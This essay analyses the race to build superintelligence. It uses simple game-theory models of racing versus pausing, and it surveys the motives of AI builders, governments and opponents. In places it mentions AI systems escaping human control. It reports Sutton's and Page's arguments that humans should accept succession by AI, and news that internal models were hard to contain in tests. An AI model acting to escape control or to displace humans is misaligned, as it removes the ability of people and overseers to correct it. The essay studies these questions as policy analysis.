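The winner's advantage might be smaller than people who favour racing assume. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, notes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A country that won the race might be unwilling to start a war to keep even a large lead over its rival. The United States had a similar lead over the Soviet Union around 1950 and didn't attack. If a race can produce only this kind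 of lead, W is lower and a pause is easier to sustain. But a government that wrongly expected the winner to take everything would race just as hard.

### A simplified race

In a simpler version of this game, winning is worth 1, a rival's win is worth 0, losing control is worth −C, and a joint pause is worth 0.5. A country that races alone is certain to win but has a probability r of losing control.

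Racing alone is worth (1 − r) − rC on average. Keeping to the pause is at least as good if C ≥ (0.5 − r)/r.

| Risk of losing control | Keeping the pause pays if C is at least |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 15% | 2.33 |
| 30% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0 |

If the risk of losing control is 50%, racing alone isn't worthwhile even if losing control is no worse than a rival's win. At a 1% risk, racing alone is worthwhile unless a country thinks losing control is 49 times as bad as winning is good. Two governments with the same values could therefore make opposite choices because their engineers gave them different estimates of the risk.

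The pause could also be worth less than 0.5. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes the income countries earn from AI before the race ends. If giving up that income reduced the value of the pause to 0.4, C would have to be at least 3 at a 15% risk, up from 2.33.

The calculation changes if the rival will race anyway. Staying out is then worth −rC, because the country can't win but still suffers if the rival loses control. If it joins on even terms and the overall risk stays the same, it has half the chance of a safe win, so joining is worth 0.5(1 − r) − rC. Joining is therefore better by 0.5(1 − r), however large C is. This gain falls from 0.425 at a risk of 15% to 0.05 at 90%, and reaches zero only if loss of control is certain.

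So a government could believe that the race will probably kill everyone and still have a reason to join it, because staying out would forfeit its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

That conclusion assumes that joining doesn't increase the risk, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close competitor makes the leader cut corners on safety. Suppose the chance of losing control is 15% if one country races alone and 25% if two race each other. Joining is then a mistake if C is more than 3.75. Staying out is also more attractive in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a country that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning, and wins safely if it does.

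The next table shows the scores at a constant 15% risk for a country that thinks losing control is as bad as winning is good and for one that thinks it is five times as bad.

| | C = 1 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Its rival races alone | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 |

If both countries think C, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with 0.275 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both paused. If both think C is 5, they are in a trust dilemma, and each should pause if it is at least 52% sure that the other will. Advocates of racing and of cooperation can thus both be reasoning correctly from different views of how bad a catastrophe would be. Similarly, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*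 (Root, 2026) begins with a plain race and finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

### Racing for rank

The discussion so far has treated losing control of a superintelligence as at least as bad as losing to a rival. Someone who cared only about their rank among humans might disagree. According to the argument from relative status, human ranks would stop mattering under an uncontrolled superintelligence, and people of low rank might welcome that.

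Suppose two people care only about how they rank against each other. Each scores 1 for being above the other, 0.5 for being equal and 0 for being below. One is ahead today. If an uncontrolled AI spared them both and made them equal, the leader's score would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the other person's would rise from 0 to 0.5.

The follower should therefore want to build the AI whatever the risk. If it builds the AI alone, it has a probability 1 − r of ending up on top and a probability r of being levelled, for an average value of 1 − 0.5r. This is 0.925 at a 15% risk and 0.5 even if loss of control is certain, both better than the follower's present 0. An agreement to pause could hold only if someone compensated the follower or enforced the pause.

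The leader already scores 1, so a superintelligence can only lower that score. If nobody else will build one, the leader should want none to be built. If the follower is certain to build one, the leader should join the race, since staying out is worth 0.5r and joining on even terms is worth 0.5. Joining therefore gains the leader 0.5(1 − r), the same as for the countries.

These results follow arithmetically from the assumed scores, so they are not evidence about what real people want. They do show that the argument from relative status gives people different reasons depending on their current status. The argument is that a superintelligence would take away the status the elite now have, which would be a personal loss for the elite but someone else's loss for everyone else.

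Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make a related point about permutation, their term for people's future wealth and power having little to do with what they have now. In the extreme case, everyone draws a name from an urn and takes over that person's position. People who are badly off would gain on average, at the expense of the elite. But most people who favour helping the poor want to reduce inequality rather than have a few poor people swap places with the rich.

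#### Other motives

Valuing survival changes the follower's choice. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone. Let being dead be worth 0, being alive at the bottom L, and being alive at the top L + 1. The follower should leave the AI alone if L is at least (1 − r)/r. At a 15% risk, that means holding back if being alive at the bottom is worth at least 5.67 times as much as rising from the bottom to the top. Most people probably value their lives far more than that, though someone who would rather die than remain second might not.

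People might also compare themselves with the AI. An uncontrolled superintelligence would then rank above everyone, so the leader and the follower would both score 0. Loss of control would take twice as much from the leader as under levelling, and the follower, who gains under levelling, would neither gain nor lose. The follower would still want to race for the chance of directing the AI, unless loss of control was certain.

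An uncontrolled AI might also preserve existing ranks, for example by upholding property rights. In that case, losing control of the AI would not lower the leader's rank.

| If nobody controls the AI and it | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| makes all humans equal | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |
| stands above all humans, who mind this | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| preserves human ranks | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
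| kills everyone | L + 1 → 0 | L → 0 |

Whether someone counts as a leader or a follower depends on their reference group. Very few people could race to build a superintelligence, and almost all of them are already rich or powerful. The head of the second-best AI company is a leader compared with humanity as a whole, and has a lot to lose from levelling. But if he compares himself mainly with the head of the best company, he is a follower and has a follower's reason to take risks. If Festinger was right that people compare themselves with others of similar ability, he is more likely to compare himself with the head of the best company than with humanity as a whole.

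Age might matter too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a superintelligence might develop medicine that lets people live far longer. An 80-year-old who expects to die during a 20-year pause has less to gain from the pause than a 30-year-old who expects to outlive it. Many heads of government are old, so some may have a personal reason to hurry that most of their citizens don't share.

### Satiable wants

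The models assume that losing to a rival is bad, but how bad depends on what the loser wants. Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. Most people's wish for good food, healthcare and a comfortable home is like this, but the wish to be richer than everyone else isn't, because being richer than others is a positional good.

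The desire for power can also be satiable. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of having power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having none. Both options give power over one life on average, so someone who prefers the certain option values power over each additional life less.

As in Alexander's calculations about redistribution, satisfying such wants would cost very little after enough growth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of its output could give everyone then alive $40,000 a year. They argue that in such a world, it would matter most that the people in charge weren't completely selfish. If a very rich state gave away 0.1% of its income instead of 10%, everyone might still be able to live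 well, but if it gave nothing, billions of people could be left poor. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small number.

In the simplified race, satiable wants make control much less worth fighting for. Suppose a winning rival would let everyone else live so well that losing was worth 0.95 instead of 0, and winning 1. A pause that gave each side an even chance of eventually winning safely would be worth 0.975. Racing alone at a 15% risk of losing control would be worth at most 0.85, even if losing control did no harm beyond forfeiting the prize, so neither side would want to break the pause. If the rival raced anyway, joining would gain only about 0.02, down from 0.425.

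Many people who could race to build a superintelligence might therefore do better by securing a promise of a small share from whoever wins. Bostrom and colleagues recommend making such an agreement, something like insurance, while nobody knows who will win. Once one side was clearly ahead, it would have less reason to agree. The promise would also be worth little if nobody could enforce it against a winner with a superintelligence. A government with modest wants might then race purely because it didn't trust its rival to share.

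Some wants are neither satiable nor about rank. A person who wanted the universe to contain as many happy people as possible would value half the galaxies about half as much as all of them. Two such people with different ideas of happiness could agree to divide the galaxies, so that each was guaranteed half and neither had to risk everything on a race. Two people who each wanted to be the most powerful person alive couldn't make a similar deal, because at best they could agree to be equal, and whichever of them expected to win would refuse.

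The choice is simplest for people who have no chance of directing a superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the risk of a catastrophe, fairness entitles her to share the benefits if things go well. If nobody promises her a share, she has good reason to want the race to build superintelligence stopped.

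### An AI that nobody would need to fight over

People might have less reason to race if everyone competing planned to give a superintelligence the same aims. For example, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) recommends that a superintelligence initially do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together.

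In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave Fred box A wouldn't be helping him, because he wants the diamond. Yudkowsky proposes extending this reasoning to everyone's wishes about the future. The AI would act on what people would want if they were better informed, but only where those wishes agreed and weren't muddled. It would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's better-informed selves didn't want such a system, it would replace itself or shut down.

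One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting goals. He imagines someone called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky would ask everyone else what to do about Dennis, but delete their own names from their advice. Someone who can't say "give the world to me" has no reason to say "give it to Dennis", so their best general advice is to ignore people who ask for the world. Yudkowsky also considers terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely wish to avoid mistakes. He wouldn't want them to rely on their present beliefs, and he thinks they would say the same to him.

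If every team adopted the proposal and trusted the others to do so, a rival's success would be as good for each team as its own. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity would fall to 0 and every team would choose complete safety. In the simplified race, winning and losing would both be worth 1, so racing would risk losing control for no gain.

The proposal has serious difficulties, some of which Yudkowsky acknowledges. Nobody knows how to build such a system, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends trying only if developers are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims. People's wishes might not converge, however much they learned. The team that built the AI would have to decide what "knowing more" or "growing up together" meant, which could greatly affect the outcome. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether careful, well-meaning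 teams would still have something to fight over.

Trust would be another problem. Inspectors can count data centres, but they would find it much harder to verify that a rival's AI would serve all of humanity. A team that suspected its rival of secretly adding a clause in the rival's favour would have the usual reasons to race.

The proposal would also treat wishes about rank differently from most other wishes. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy, and one person's health rarely prevents another's, so these wishes agree. But if everyone wants to be at the top, their wishes conflict, and an AI that acted only on agreement would ignore them all. People might still agree that they want contests for rank, as they do with sport, and the AI could then allow the contests without choosing the winners.

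People who are already ahead would have the most to give up. Yudkowsky says that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, which would leave the head of the leading AI company with the same say as a shop assistant. The shop assistant would gain a say, while the company head would give up a good chance of directing the AI alone. If he mainly wanted a long and comfortable life, he would lose little by accepting an equal vote, and he would be safer if his rivals then stopped racing. If he wanted to be above everyone else, he would have no reason to accept unless he thought he was likely to lose the race or lose control of the AI.

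## Who is trying to build and control it, and what they expect

The people who could build a superintelligence give several reasons for trying, and most have given more than one. Some expect to direct it, and some fear that a rival will direct it if they don't. Others expect nobody to direct it but hope to influence its aims, and a few would be glad to see AI take over. Many people outside the AI companies want nobody to build it.

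Public statements are weak evidence of motives. A company head who calls AI immensely powerful is also advertising it, and one who says nobody can stop it has an excuse to keep building it. Private messages are better evidence, and Elon Musk's legal fight with OpenAI has made some public.

### Fear of someone else's control

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Three months earlier Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December 2015 he and Musk founded OpenAI with Greg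 Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others.

Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed billions of dollars, and they discussed turning the nonprofit into a company. OpenAI (2024) published emails from these talks in *Elon Musk Wanted an OpenAI For-Profit*. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the planned structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", where AGI means an AI that could do most cognitive work as well as people. They agreed with him that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to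 set up a company that would let Musk become a dictator.

An email Musk had sent a week earlier shows why they might have worried. He proposed appointing four of the first seven directors himself, which would have given him a majority. Ordinary shareholders would elect the other three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He expected the board to grow to about 16, which would cut his share of the votes to a quarter, and he wrote that his initial control would "change quickly". But nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have blocked new members and preserved his majority.

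Even on a board of 16, four directors who always voted together would have more than a quarter of the power. If a motion needs nine votes to pass, the four would decide the outcome in 73% of the possible combinations of the other 12 votes. On the scaled Penrose-Banzhaf index, that gives them about 34% of the power and each of the other directors about 5.5%. If Sutskever, Brockman and Altman always sided with them, the seven would decide the outcome in 98% of the possible combinations of the remaining nine votes.

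Musk seems to have wanted status as well as power. According to Sutskever and Brockman, he said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They also asked Altman why the title mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

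OpenAI selected and published the emails to defend itself against Musk, so the selection probably favours Altman's side. The emails still show that several founders feared one person controlling advanced AI years before they had a product to sell. Each worried most about somebody else having that control. Nobody in the published exchange proposed giving up the effort. In a January 2018 email, Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and proposed growing the staff to 900 by the end of 2020.

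Later companies began in a similar way. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the forefront. Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. Distrust of whoever was ahead helped produce at least three new competitors, and each gave the others another reason to hurry.

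#### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that the United States and its allies must get it before China does.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would fit decades of military research into that time. He expects such a lead to overcome even nuclear weapons, for instance by finding submarines and sabotaging missiles with tiny drones.

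Aschenbrenner most fears a dictator with an obedient superintelligence and a robot army, who might rule forever. He says he values democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants people to be able to correct their mistakes.

He also argues that a large lead is the best protection against losing control. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its AI safe and still be a year and a half ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

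Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about whether a technological lead could defeat a country that has them. The argument also works only if Americans control their own superintelligence. Even then, Aschenbrenner expects a "terrible temptation" to use that power against opponents, and he hopes the checks in the American constitution will hold. After publishing the essay, he started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he now profits from some of the growth he predicts.

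Aschenbrenner's advice could also help create the rival he fears. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it. Their three risks are that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, the race leads to war, and humanity loses control of AI altogether. Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough to avoid all three. Rendall and colleagues reply that nobody can guarantee who will win, and each side's attempt to get ahead makes war and carelessness more likely.

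### Expecting to direct it

Some builders say humans will stay in charge. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that he wants to give everyone a superintelligence to use for their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that would direct it centrally. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls his aim "humanist superintelligence", which would have limits and always serve people. He has said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its makers' control.

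Promising customers that they will be in charge also helps companies sell AI to the public, and no customer can check what a superintelligence would do. Zuckerberg's plan would also leave Meta, as the maker of everyone's AI, with considerable power.

Political leaders may have simpler expectations. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They expect leaders to want AI that serves the leaders' own interests rather than humanity's. They also expect governments that don't seek power to lose influence to those that do. But they think policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A president who wants to win at AI may therefore just want better weapons and a richer country, without having considered whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

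### Expecting nobody to direct it

Musk no longer expects anyone to be in control for long. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with *The Economist*, he guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He says humans are unlikely to still be in control in ten years, because it is hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of humans. He thinks the most likely result is "amazing abundance", in which people can have anything they can think of. Reminded that he once gave a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, he replies that the risk is still not zero but that he has decided to look on the bright side.

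Musk builds AI through xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. He says he can't see a way to stop AI, so he can either be sad about it or "join the club". He also says that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it.

If Musk is right, the United States would gain much less from winning the race than Aschenbrenner hopes, because Americans, like everyone else, would have as little power over the AI as chimpanzees have over humans. Both men expect the race to continue, but Aschenbrenner thinks a careful winner could stay in charge.

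Musk could still have a selfless reason to build an AI he can't control, if he thinks he would give it better aims than his rivals would. In another interview he said that people can try to make sure AI has values that lead it to spread intelligence through the universe. A parent has similar influence over a child who will one day be stronger. But anyone who believes their own values are unusually good can use this argument, and most people probably believe that.

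He also accepts that his efforts made matters worse by his own standards. He helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and he says all this sped up AI, which he did not intend. This weakens the excuse that joining makes no difference. In the simplified race, that assumption made joining worthwhile however bad a catastrophe would be.

Musk's conduct in 2023 also fits more than one motive. In March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI says he started xAI the same month. He might have sincerely wanted a pause and started xAI in case it didn't happen, but a pause would also have given xAI time to catch up.

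#### Welcoming rule by AI

A few people in the field would welcome the end of human control. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that AIs will succeed humans and that people shouldn't resist. He thinks of such machines as humanity's offspring and has kept trying to build them.

Larry Page, who co-founded Google, may hold a similar view. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party in which Page defended digital life as the natural next step in evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for siding with humans. Page hasn't set out this view in public. Musk has often repeated the story as a reason for founding OpenAI.

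A wish for power over other humans doesn't easily explain this position, since Sutton and Page would lose their influence along with everyone else. They might still hope for fame as the creators of humanity's successors, if the successors cared about that.

### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China, the two governments best placed to build a superintelligence, agreed in 2026 to start formal talks about AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that Trump and Xi Jinping made the agreement when they met in Beijing in May.

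Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) takes this to mean without new restrictions. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials had just held the first AI dialogue even as Trump rejected guardrails in public.

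In a short written commitment at the summit, China and the United States agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this commitment seventh of the eight. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

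Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said on television that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

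Talks on the same subject had produced a firmer but narrower result two years earlier, in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported at the time that the White House put this in a statement and that China's official summary echoed it. The agreement didn't require either country to give up anything it was known to be planning.

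Neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised not to build a superintelligence. The White House's wording can mislead because it now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed on the term. Bessent's remark about military decisions that "SI makes" therefore covers today's systems.

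"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. Xi could want AI to remain under human control and mean control by the Chinese Communist Party. An officer who approves whatever an AI recommends would satisfy Bessent's description but have only formal authority.

The talks suggest that both leaders see some danger in AI, or at least want people to think so. Their conduct shows that they still want to be ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States needed to keep its lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. China objects to these restrictions and would benefit from an agreement that slowed the United States down, so its calls for caution are hard to interpret.

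### Delays and doubts inside the companies

Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a leading company slowing itself down. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improves the filters that prevent misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

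The delay probably cost Anthropic money, which makes it better evidence of concern than a speech would be. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and its competitors haven't promised to wait. A delay can also be good publicity for a company that presents itself as careful, so Anthropic's motive could be fear of a catastrophe, a wish to keep customers' trust, or both.

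Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe anyone can safely release the companies' strongest internal models. According to Axios, those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

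Staff are also debating whether the companies should keep future models for their own use. This might protect the public from misuse, but it would give a few hundred people exclusive access to the most capable AI in the world, which could make a coup easier. Anthropic has pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

Axios relied on insiders' accounts, which can't show how many employees share these fears. The people who talk to reporters may be the most worried, and the most worried may already have left. Those who stay might expect to do more good inside than outside, or they might like the work and the pay.

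### People who want it stopped

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Requiring public support would give people outside AI companies some say in the decision.

More than 800 people had signed it when it came out, and over 100,000 more signed later. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice also signed, as did Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

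The heads of the leading AI companies were not among the original signatories of the call for a ban, which would have stopped their own work. However, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Polls suggest that most Americans would support restrictions. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% said that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and the rest were unsure.

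Both organisations favour restrictions and paid for the polls, which may have affected the questions. Many respondents had probably thought little about the subject, and people who dislike an idea in a survey don't necessarily vote on it. Still, the results count against the idea that people of low rank would welcome an uncontrolled AI because it would bring down the elite. If most people cared mainly about bringing down the elite, more of them should want one built. They seem to care more about safety, or perhaps they expect the elite to benefit from AI anyway.

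### Are established elites more cautious than challengers?

If people cared only about rank, those at the top would want nobody to build a superintelligence, and those just below them would want to risk building one. Recent events only partly fit this prediction.

| Who | Position | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2015 | Behind Google | Joined the race |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At or near the front | Delayed training |
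| American government, 2026 | Ahead of China | Resisted guardrails, then discussed some |
| Chinese government, 2026 | Behind the United States | Called for human control |

The two companies behaved as the theory predicts, and the two governments did roughly the opposite. Each case also has other explanations. Anthropic's lead may have made a delay feasible without making its managers any more afraid of losing their status. China may want limits because they would help it catch up.

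It is also hard to say who counts as a challenger. When Musk helped found OpenAI, he was already a billionaire but was behind Google in AI. Mullen and Prince Harry are elite by most standards, but neither had any prospect of directing a superintelligence, so they would lose little from a ban. AI companies also attract people of any rank who think the risk is worth taking. Nobody has compared people who differ in rank but have the same chance of controlling AI and the same view of its dangers, so the evidence cannot show whether established elites are more cautious than challengers.
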